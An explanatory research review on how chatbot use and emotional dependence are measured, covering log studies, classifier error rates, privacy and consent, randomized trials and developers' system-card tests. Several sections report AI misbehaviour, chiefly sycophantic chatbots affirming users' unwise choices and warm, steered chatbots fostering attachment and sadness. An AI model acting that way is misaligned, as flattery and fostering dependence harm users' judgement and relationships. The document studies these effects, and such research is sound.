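Few studies have directly compared reported AI use with logs. The two didn't match in Zhao's trial, and the teachers in Sierra Leone reported more use than the logs showed, though some of them may have been correctly counting chats on a colleague's phone. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis by Voncken (2025), concludes that surveys give a workable indication of how much people use ChatGPT but easily miss short exchanges. The thesis compared groups, so it can't show whether any one person's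 answers were accurate.

People may be worse at describing how they use AI. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 adults which of eight kinds of personal help they had sought from chatbots, such as making a decision for them or editing a message, and then analysed about 140,000 messages from the participants' chat histories. Only 12 people correctly named the kind they sought most often, when random guessing would have produced six or seven. Participants tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking and underestimate how often they asked what to think or do.

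Some of these mismatches may come from errors in the software's labelling. When it labelled a message as a request to interpret the user's own or someone else's feelings or behaviour, one human annotator agreed 30% of the time and another 47%. Nearly all participants accepted the analysis as accurate afterwards, but people may readily accept a plausible description of themselves.

People also seem bad at predicting their own AI use. In an experiment described in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did so when they had the chance.

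For children, only comparisons between separate groups are available. Aura recorded AI use by 45% of those aged 13 to 17. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 1,458 teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025, in which 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots. Only 51% of parents thought their teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*.

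This doesn't mean that teenagers exaggerated, because Pew's survey took place at least five months after the usage study ended, and Aura did not record use in browsers or by voice. Estimates also depend on how AI use is defined. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86% of those aged 9 to 17 had used AI "in some form", which is much broader than typing in an AI app.

Teenagers also have reasons to hide their chatbot use. *Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens* (2025) argues that university students may not admit to using AI when the line between legitimate help and cheating is unclear. Teenagers may also hide sexual role-play, which few 13-year-olds would report in a survey that a parent might see. Recorded text is probably most valuable for studying behaviour like this, while a simple question may be enough to find out whether a teenager has ever used ChatGPT.

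### Aura's role in the research

Aura employed five of the usage study's eight authors and six of the message study's nine, and some held shares in the company. Aura sells monitoring to parents, so it could benefit if they become more worried about chatbots. Two of the university authors had also done paid work connected with lawsuits over social media. The papers disclose these interests.

The usage study's main finding, that most children typed very little, does little to promote Aura. The message study needs more caution because its results depend on how the researchers defined and coded the themes. Outsiders can request the aggregate figures, but they can't recode the messages because the raw text isn't public. Releasing it would expose the children's private messages, but an independent team could code a sample inside Aura's secure system.

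### Consent and privacy

When parents install Aura, they confirm that they are the child's legal guardian and accept terms and a privacy policy, which allows the company to use "deidentified, aggregated" data for research. The researchers didn't ask parents for separate consent or ask the children to agree. An ethics board, the WCG institutional review board, waived both requirements.

Maheux and colleagues explain the grounds for the waiver under the Common Rule, the American regulations on research with people. The board had to find that the research posed no more than minimal risk, that the waiver wouldn't harm participants' rights or welfare, that the study couldn't practicably be done without it, and that the data were properly deidentified.

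The researchers took several precautions. They received no identifying details except the year of birth, combined all children under ten into one group and invented the example messages in the paper. OpenAI agreed not to retain the text its models processed. Families could ask Aura to delete their data, and users could turn off the keyboard at any time.

Relying on volunteers also has a scientific drawback, because people who take part may differ from those who don't. Of the 139 adults whom Cheng and colleagues invited to donate their chat histories, only 52 completed the study. If Aura's families had been asked to volunteer in a similar way, many of the children with the most to hide would probably have been missing from the sample. Maheux and colleagues argue that the public needs to know how children use AI, and that companies already use such data commercially.

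Parents who install a safety app may not realise that researchers could study their children's sexual role-play. The word "aggregated" doesn't make this clear, because although the published results are aggregated, the language model processed each child's messages day by day and two people read hundreds of these records. The ethics board also made its decision in July 2024, before the children had typed any of the messages studied and before the researchers had noticed how common violence was.

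Like donated chats, the messages may also contain private details about family and friends. The message study excluded directly identifying information, but its main text doesn't explain how the researchers handled such details. A child may not be free to turn off the keyboard if a parent insists on keeping it on, and a child who doesn't know about the research has no reason to turn it off to avoid being studied.

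How hard it is to get consent also varies. In Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, 992 of the 1,102 active panel members, all adults, agreed to share their individual browsing records. They had already joined a panel that tracked their browsing, so families would probably agree less often. But Maheux and colleagues themselves cite evidence that young people are keen to share deidentified data for research on their wellbeing, which is a good reason to ask them.

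Aura could add a separate question about research when families sign up, and ask teenagers as well as parents. It could also adapt the design used by Cheng and colleagues, who let participants review a file of labels and usage figures, with none of their messages in it, before deciding whether to share it. With children, the researchers would have to decide who sees the file. Showing it to a parent could reveal a teenager's sexuality or a complaint about that parent, so asking permission this way could harm the child more than the research itself.

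## Reading emotional dependence from ChatGPT's own logs

Aura's keyboard captured only what children typed, but OpenAI has both sides of its users' conversations with ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that the company had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it began working with MIT in the autumn of 2024. Alongside the trial with MIT, Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations, in which users chose what to talk about and for how long.

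The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to affect people's feelings more than text. They compared a random selection of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Once someone qualified as a power user, the researchers tracked them until the study ended.

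In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 other conversations, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But when the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice. The researchers could not have learned this from the logs alone.

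### Two tiers of questions

A language model labelled each conversation by answering up to 25 yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call classifiers. Five are broad and cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 are more specific, such as whether the user says they prefer the chatbot to people. Of these 20, twelve are about the user's messages, six are about ChatGPT's, and two are about an exchange between them.

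Each specific classifier is linked to at least one broad classifier, and the model runs it only if a linked broad one returns yes. Otherwise the answer is recorded as no. A request for an omelette recipe should therefore need only the five broad classifiers. The study made about 36 million classifications, or roughly 12 per conversation, so this design seems to have avoided about half of the possible classifications. It can also compound errors, because if the broad tier catches 90% of relevant conversations and the specific tier catches 90% of those, the system finds only 81%.

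The "Pet Name" classifier, for example, has a model answer yes, no or unsure to the question "Does the assistant's message involve the use of a pet name", with "honey", "sweetie" and "baby" as examples. In a sample conversation, a user calls ChatGPT their best friend and it replies "Neat!", so the correct answer is no. The model is also instructed to ignore any story that the user wants help writing.

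When a classifier flags ChatGPT's use of a pet name, it describes ChatGPT's behaviour, and the user may not have wanted the name. Even the classifiers for user messages detect only what someone expressed in a chat. Dependence is a pattern in a person's life, so one needy conversation after a bad day isn't enough to establish it.

Another problem is that long conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. In the trial, the model classified each message separately, and one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of messages, it would wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so this error alone would make them look more emotional.

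Phang and colleagues tested an adjusted score, which is the chance that a random sample of *K* messages would include at least one flagged message:

adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) ÷ C(*N*, *K*)

Here *N* is the number of judged messages, *m* is the number flagged, and C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. If *K* is 10, a conversation with one flagged message out of 100 scores 0.1 instead of 1. In the trial, the adjustment lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat, but these users still triggered the classifiers more than lighter users did. In the platform study, the model judged each conversation as a whole, so the size of any similar bias there is unknown.

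The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but published no error rates. They say the results describe overall patterns and are not precise judgements about individual conversations.

### A small group with many emotional conversations

Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random voice users did, in some cases more than twice as often. The researchers looked more closely at the roughly 6,000 power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English, and counted how many of each person's conversations triggered each classifier.

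Most classifiers flagged fewer than 1% of conversations for most of these people. Emotional language appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and a few people had it in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked people separately for each classifier, so the 600 people in the top tenth for pet names may not be the same as those in the top tenth for seeking support.

An average would hide this small group, just as it hid the heaviest users in Aura's data. All 6,000 users were also unusual, since each had been among the heaviest voice users on at least one day. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many of ChatGPT's users, then more than 400 million a week, talked to it this way.

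### Did people become more emotional over time?

The researchers followed the power users for up to three months. For each person and classifier, they calculated the share of conversations flagged each day and fitted a straight line to those daily shares. They included only people with at least 14 days of use, about half the group. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, while a minority sloped upwards.

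Some upward slopes would appear even if nobody changed. Suppose a man has two conversations a day, each with a constant 20% chance of triggering a classifier. Chance alone would typically make his line rise or fall by about 24 percentage points over 14 days, and by about 10 points over 90 days. Phang and colleagues don't report how many slopes were steeper than chance would produce.

The downward slopes may also be misleading. People entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, perhaps during a crisis or just after discovering voice mode, so many would have used ChatGPT less intensely afterwards anyway. The researchers acknowledge that this selection method may have biased the results. They also lacked information about events in users' lives, so they couldn't tell whether a rise came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from an event such as a divorce.

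### Matching chats to survey answers

OpenAI used a short pop-up survey to ask users how they saw ChatGPT and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. The survey appeared only on the website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, even though voice mode was at first available only in the mobile app.

None of the eleven questions was about loneliness. The closest was whether using ChatGPT had increased or decreased people's desire to interact with others. Power users were slightly more likely than the random voice users to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

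Only about 400 power users had answered the survey and had enough English conversations for the researchers to compare their answers with their chats. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, especially the ones for affection and for seeking support, so the classifiers seem to detect something users would recognise. But if one in ten of the 400 strongly agreed that ChatGPT was a friend, that group would have only 40 people. OpenAI also had no record of whether any of them had become lonelier.

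OpenAI's summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), makes the study sound larger than it was. It describes an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", but the full report gives about 36 million as the number of classifications.

### More recent estimates

Seven months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The company looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, a much narrower category than emotional language. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of the 800 million weekly users at the time was 1.2 million people.

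OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed signs every week, the annual figure would also be 0.15%, which would suggest a lasting problem. If they were different people each week, it would be 7.8%, which would suggest that each had one difficult week.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied a wider range of personal conversations in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). It classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 as "affective", meaning that the user wanted something like relationship advice, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. A conversation counted as companionship if the user wanted friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or an emotional connection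 with Claude or a character it played.

These figures are low partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay. On Character.AI, almost every user who donated chats to Zhang and colleagues' study had at least one companionship conversation.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that users in the sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations in any affective category. So a few heavy users didn't drive the results, but the average might be just as low if heavy users were common. If Anthropic sampled 1% of conversations, a user who had 50 companionship chats in the two weeks sampled would more likely than not be missing from the sample.

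The newest study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from unique users. Roughly 6% asked for personal guidance, meaning advice on what to do about something in the user's own life. Of the guidance conversations, 27% were about health, 26% about careers and 12% about relationships. The 6% figure isn't evidence that emotional use doubled in a year, because it includes questions like "Should I take the job?" even when the person has no emotional need to discuss them, and leaves out chats from people who only want company.

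An internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times contains a higher figure for ChatGPT: users seek life advice in 15% of chats. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarises the newspaper's report, which says that nearly half of those chats concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI has not released the 15% figure.

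Survey figures are higher still. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% of weekly users |
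| Anthropic, June 2025 | Companionship and roleplay | Under 0.5% of conversations |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | All affective conversations | 2.9% of conversations |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | About 6% of conversations, after filtering for unique users |
| Faisal, November 2026 | Requests for life advice on ChatGPT | About 15% of conversations |
| Gawel, November 2026 | Any use for emotional support or mental health | Nearly a third of users |

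The survey and log figures can all be accurate. Suppose 100 people each have 30 conversations a month, and 33 of those people each have two or three emotional ones. A third of the users would have used AI for emotional support, but only about 2.8% of the conversations would be emotional.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false positives when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users, or 1%, are emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A classifier with 90% sensitivity would flag 90 of them. If its specificity is 97%, it would also wrongly flag 3% of the other 9,900 users, or 297. Only 90 of the 387 flagged users, or 23%, would be dependent.

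At OpenAI's estimated prevalence of 0.15%, only 4% of the people the same classifier flagged would be real cases. For half of them to be real cases, the classifier would need a specificity of nearly 99.9%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says that finding a useful share of real cases means accepting some false alarms.

How a company can reasonably respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suggesting a break to a ChatGPT user who doesn't need one does little harm, but alerting a relative is more serious. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact, who would be notified if the user might need support. At 23% accuracy, more than three in four such notifications about dependence would be false alarms.

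Waiting for a second flag could reduce the share of users who are wrongly flagged. If the classifier's errors in two weeks were independent, 81 dependent users and about nine others would be flagged twice, so 90% of the people flagged twice would be dependent. But the errors probably aren't independent, because someone who writes love stories with ChatGPT every week could be wrongly flagged every week. OpenAI's work on recognising risks that only become clear over time has focused on self-harm and harm to others.

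A classifier that is too inaccurate for judging individuals can still be useful for tracking trends, provided its error rates stay the same. The share of users it flags is:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

| True share | Specificity | Flagged share | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 3.87% | 23% |
| 2% | 97% | 4.74% | 38% |
| 1% | 96% | 4.86% | 19% |

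In the second row, the number of dependent users doubles, but the flagged share rises by less than a quarter. In the third, a one-point drop in specificity raises the flagged share by more than the doubling did, although nobody has become more dependent. Specificity could drop like this if a new model wrote more warmly or if more users took up roleplay.

If a company knew its classifier's error rates, it could rearrange the formula to estimate the true share. It would need to measure those rates again whenever the chatbot, its users or the classifier changed. OpenAI warned that its later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and methods would keep changing. Running each new classifier on a stored sample of old conversations would show how much of a change in the figures came from the method.

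How companies define a real case adds more uncertainty. In Anthropic's validation, human reviewers and Claude agreed on the type of affective conversation 84.3% of the time. The reviewers checked only 100 conversations, all from users who had chosen to share them, so the check is weak evidence about errors in categories as rare as companionship.

### What happens outside the chat

A provider's logs don't show what a user does after closing the app. Suppose a widower talks to ChatGPT every night for two months and then stops. ChatGPT's logs would look the same whether he had joined a walking group, switched to Replika or become too depressed to talk to anyone.

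Heavier use is just as ambiguous, because someone may use a chatbot to rehearse difficult conversations before having them, or to avoid them. In the MIT trial, people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes on average, but OpenAI couldn't tell from that average which kind of user it was looking at.

In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned in their chats with Claude that they had also sought support from friends, family, professionals or digital sources. The other 78% may have done so without mentioning it. The company notes that transcripts can't show whom people would have asked if they hadn't asked Claude, which researchers would need to know to measure displacement.

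The tone of a conversation is also weak evidence about wellbeing. Anthropic compared the first three and last three messages that people sent in longer affective conversations, and found that the last three were slightly more positive. The change could be real relief, but people may also describe a problem in upsetting terms first and then discuss it more neutrally. The companion trial by De Freitas and colleagues suggested that even real relief might not last until the next day.

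### Analysis without human readers

For the platform study, classifiers labeled 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them, and the researchers stored only the labels. However, they had to attach the labels to an internal user number to follow people over time and match them to the survey. These records are sensitive even without the text, since they could show that someone triggered the "Fear of Addiction" classifier on nine days.

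Errors are also harder to find when no person reads the conversations. If a classifier flags a line from a play as a cry for help, nobody will notice. Anthropic reduced this problem by having people check conversations that users had chosen to share as feedback, but users may be less willing to share their most private chats.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses for its larger studies. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private information, and software groups similar summaries into clusters. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and another check removes any that still contain private information. Analysts see these descriptions instead of the conversations.

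Clio recovered the topics of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Still, Tamkin and colleagues don't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because Clio produces free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can be extracted from Clio's output.

The minimum cluster size protects the privacy of people with unusual problems by keeping those problems out of the results. If the minimum were 50 conversations and 30 people each had one conversation about leaving their partner for Claude, Clio would discard a cluster containing only those conversations. It would also discard a cluster of 200 such conversations from one person, because they would all come from one account. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious.

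When Anthropic looks for people who break its rules, it doesn't apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. The company could look for its most dependent users in the same way. Whether it should depends on the loss of privacy and the harm from false alarms.

### Consent and the courts

Phang and colleagues write that users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, and participants in the trial gave explicit consent. For the 3 million ordinary conversations, the researchers relied on OpenAI's policy on using customer data. Observing people is less intrusive than experimenting on them, but someone who confides in ChatGPT about a miscarriage may not expect the company to label the conversation for research. Asking first would respect people's wishes, but the volunteers would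 again differ from everyone else.

Stored chats could also be important court evidence of what a model said to someone in distress. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a California court had combined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file more. The company said such cases inherently involve private information.

Deleting chats sooner would keep more of that information out of court, but it would also prevent researchers from following users for a year or checking an old estimate with a better classifier.

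### Checking a company's figures

OpenAI and Anthropic have published many of their classifier prompts, so outsiders can test these prompts on donated or public conversations. But outsiders can't run them on the companies' logs, so they can't check the estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of attachment, or find out what the figure would be under a broader definition. Companies have a commercial interest in low estimates, and Tamkin and colleagues note that competition also discourages them from releasing usage data.

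OpenAI publishes some aggregate data on how people use ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for example, covers how often people use it and for what range of tasks. More statistics like these would be useful, but they would still come from the company and depend on the categories it chooses.

As with Aura's data, an independent team could instead label a sample inside the company's secure system. Reading only flagged conversations would show how many flags were wrong but not how many cases the classifier had missed. A simple random sample would find few of the missed cases. If 0.15% of users were dependent and the classifier missed a tenth of them, 10,000 unflagged users would include only one or two. The team would need to oversample people the classifier had nearly flagged, and weight the results to correct for this.

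## Using these measures to test an AI model before and after release

A developer that wants to know whether a new model is safe for its users has to compare it with an alternative, such as the model it will replace or a less warm version of the same model. Zhao's trial compared using AI with giving it up, so it can't show which of two models is safer. Three other trials come closer to comparing models because they randomly assigned people to versions of a chatbot that behaved differently.

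### Five doses of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its replies in one direction. Multiplying the vector by a positive number made the chatbot act like a friend, joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user, while a negative number made it formal and distant. The trial used multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

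Steering a model is more complicated than giving it a written instruction to "be warm", but users can't undo it as easily. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, who talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Before and after the four weeks, participants completed the eight-item UCLA scale, the six-item Lubben scale and short questionnaires on wellbeing, depression and anxiety. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for social health and one for emotional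 health.

Social health was 0.04 SD better with the warm settings than with the cold ones (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). So over a month, the warm settings are unlikely to have lowered social health by more than about 0.02 SD relative to the cold ones, which is a very precise result for this field. This comparison doesn't show whether daily chatting is harmless, because everyone chatted daily. A parallel trial gave 1,506 people a single session, but people weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

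The topic mattered slightly. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who discussed policy.

Warmth had clearer effects on people's attachment to the chatbot. On 100-point scales, people felt 10 points more understood by the warm versions and 6 points sadder when the week's conversations with them ended. Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Warm versions were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

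About 23% of participants became sadder at the end of each week's chats while liking the chatbot less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call decoupled dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one produces one extra case. This figure is easy to read too much into because it counts only the direction of each person's trend, so someone whose sadness rose by a point counts as much as someone who was distraught. Sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot anyway.

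The researchers added one measure that didn't rely on self-report. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning them more. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than the others (65.6 against 35.9). But goodbyes were no more common on average with warm versions than with cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, some of them probably out of politeness.

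### Three weeks of agreement

A sycophantic chatbot affirms what its user thinks whether or not the user is right. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of its effects. The longest lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 American adults, who talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, like ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

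People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7. That difference is about as large as if one in five people had answered one point lower. The two groups didn't differ in how much time they reported spending with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues report an effect of 0.20 SD, but they divided by the standard deviation of people's averages across the weekly surveys. Averages vary less between people than single answers do, so the same difference would be smaller on the scale used for most of the other trials. If a person's answers in different weeks correlated at 0.6, the effect on that scale would be about 0.17 SD.

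Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. Of the four primary outcomes, only people's inclination to ask the AI for advice instead of friends and family showed a clear effect. The sycophantic version didn't significantly change how well people felt understood by others, their intellectual humility or their tendency to rate themselves above average. The group without a chatbot didn't fill in the weekly surveys, so it's unclear whether the sycophantic version lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

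Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but their test statistic fits a comparison of only the three chatbot groups. About 16% of people in those groups didn't finish, compared with 10% in the group without a chatbot. This gap matters little for the satisfaction result, which compares two chatbot groups, but it would matter for any comparison with people who had no chatbot.

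These findings are compatible with the null result of Kirk and colleagues. Their steering vector also made the chatbot more sycophantic, so both trials tested something similar. But someone can enjoy conversations with friends a little less without losing any friends or feeling lonelier, at least within a month. Participants in both trials didn't know which version of the chatbot they had, so demand effects are less of a worry than in a trial where people know they have given up AI.

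### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026, *Tailored to you*) tested personalisation. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had no information about them, one received summaries of their previous conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

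Kirk and colleagues found that people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and that personalisation made no difference to this increase. Memory also had little effect on most outcomes. The main results don't include loneliness, and five days would be a short time for it to change.

In the trial, people's own ratings of how intimate their conversations were rose at the same rate in all three groups. But the number of personal disclosures in their messages rose faster among people whose chatbot remembered them, by about one extra disclosure per ten sessions. This result is exploratory (p = 0.011, uncorrected for multiple tests), so it may not hold up. If it does, people may tell a chatbot more without noticing.

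Akbulut and colleagues also write that two of the three groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but the coefficients they report don't establish this. The coefficients show that people who started equally comfortable asking friends and chatbots ended up less comfortable asking friends than chatbots, which could have happened because they became more comfortable asking chatbots.

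| Trial | Participants and length | What varied | Social result | Measures beyond self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | Five levels of relationship-seeking | No significant effect on social health | Whether people said goodbye |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging replies, or no chatbot | Lower satisfaction with social interactions, same reported time with others | None among the outcomes |
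| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, five days | No personal information, memory or a profile | Closeness to the chatbot rose in every group | Disclosures in chats, and acceptance of impossible suggestions |

### What developers test before release

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test of emotional reliance, which is unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The test gives the model difficult conversations, and a second language model checks whether the first model's replies break OpenAI's policy. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model to 97.6% for the October version.

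Part of that rise may come from OpenAI building the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each reply badly in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%, even though they are equally safe. OpenAI had worked on the problem with more than 170 mental health experts, so much of the improvement is probably real, but the two scores can't show how much.

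Testing a model with live users can give a different result from testing it on a fixed set of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports both kinds of test, with the live comparison run shortly before release. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the fixed test but better with live users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. The fixed test uses very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so it measures something closer to the worst case.

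By May 2026, OpenAI was testing with simulated users who respond to whatever the model writes, so problems can build up over a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, which doesn't show how the violations are distributed. If 10 out of 1,000 messages encourage dependence, the model scores 99% whether those messages are spread over ten conversations or all go to one simulated user.

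OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a separate test of how the model responds to users under 18. The model should refuse romantic role-play with them and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-6 Astra scored better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance and five other topics. OpenAI warns that the scores come from difficult cases and don't show how often the model breaks the rules in ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated how often banned content would appear in a sample that resembled normal traffic.

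Anthropic similarly tests how its models handle requests related to users' wellbeing. Its account of how it protects users focuses mainly on conversations about suicide and on sycophancy.

All of these tests score the model's replies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI asks only whether a reply broke its policy, when the important question is whether the reply helps or harms the user. Simulated users have no real social life, so testing with them can't show whether people call their family less after using the model. A model that tells people to see their friends could pass every test even if people enjoy its company so much that they don't bother to go.

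Reply tests are still worth running because they take hours instead of weeks, expose nobody to a harmful model and can cover situations too dangerous to include in a trial. But a developer would need evidence that models with better scores leave people less dependent or less lonely. Kirk's design could provide that evidence if the developer ran the five settings through the test and checked whether the scores predicted which ones increased attachment.

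### What the law asks for

Rules in America and Europe require some evidence about users' wellbeing, mostly about emergencies. SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts. Neither law requires companies to measure whether their users have become lonelier.

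The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess each year whether their services could seriously harm people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must do so again before launching features likely to have a critical effect on such risks. The act doesn't say how to measure wellbeing, so a company could rely on expert opinion instead of a trial. The duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, each with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

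The EU's AI Act applies to the models themselves. Developers who sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health. These could include loneliness, but the code doesn't require developers to measure it.

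### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly:

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's scores at the start and the end. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d.

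For a d of 0.10, about the size of the fall in loneliness in Zhao's trial, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group (2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01) without adjusting for starting scores. Adjusting for starting scores that correlate at 0.8 with the final ones multiplies this number by 1 − r², or 0.36, reducing it to about 565.

| Smallest effect to detect | No starting score | r = 0.73 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
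| 0.20 SD | 392 | 184 | 142 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,568 | 733 | 565 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,272 | 2,930 | 2,258 |

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic over a month, since the interval for social health in Kirk's trial is about as narrow as the formula predicts with that value. If 15% of people drop out, a trial that needs 565 per group should recruit 665 per group.

The cost is modest for a company that trains large models. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, paying 1,130 people to each complete 20 sessions of 15 minutes would cost about £68,000.

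Finding no significant difference isn't enough for a safety decision. A trial with 50 people per group would miss a rise in loneliness of 0.20 SD about six times in ten, even with r at 0.8, so a developer could get a reassuring result by keeping the trial small. A better rule is to set a limit in advance, such as 0.10 SD, and approve the model only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. By the same formula, if the new model is truly no worse than the old one, a trial with 565 people per group has an 80% chance of showing that it doesn't raise loneliness by 0.10 SD or more.

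### Questionnaires for the release decision

A trial like this could inform the decision whether to make a new model, or a warmer personality, the default for everyone. The main outcome should be a full loneliness scale, since it measures the harm itself and has the best evidence of validity. Participants would use either the new model or the current one for at least four weeks, without knowing which they had.

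Testing too many outcomes is the most likely cause of a false alarm. With four independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% even if nothing has changed. Choosing one main outcome beforehand prevents most of these false alarms. Questions about the chatbot itself can also mislead. In Kirk's trial, for example, sadness rose just as the trial was ending.

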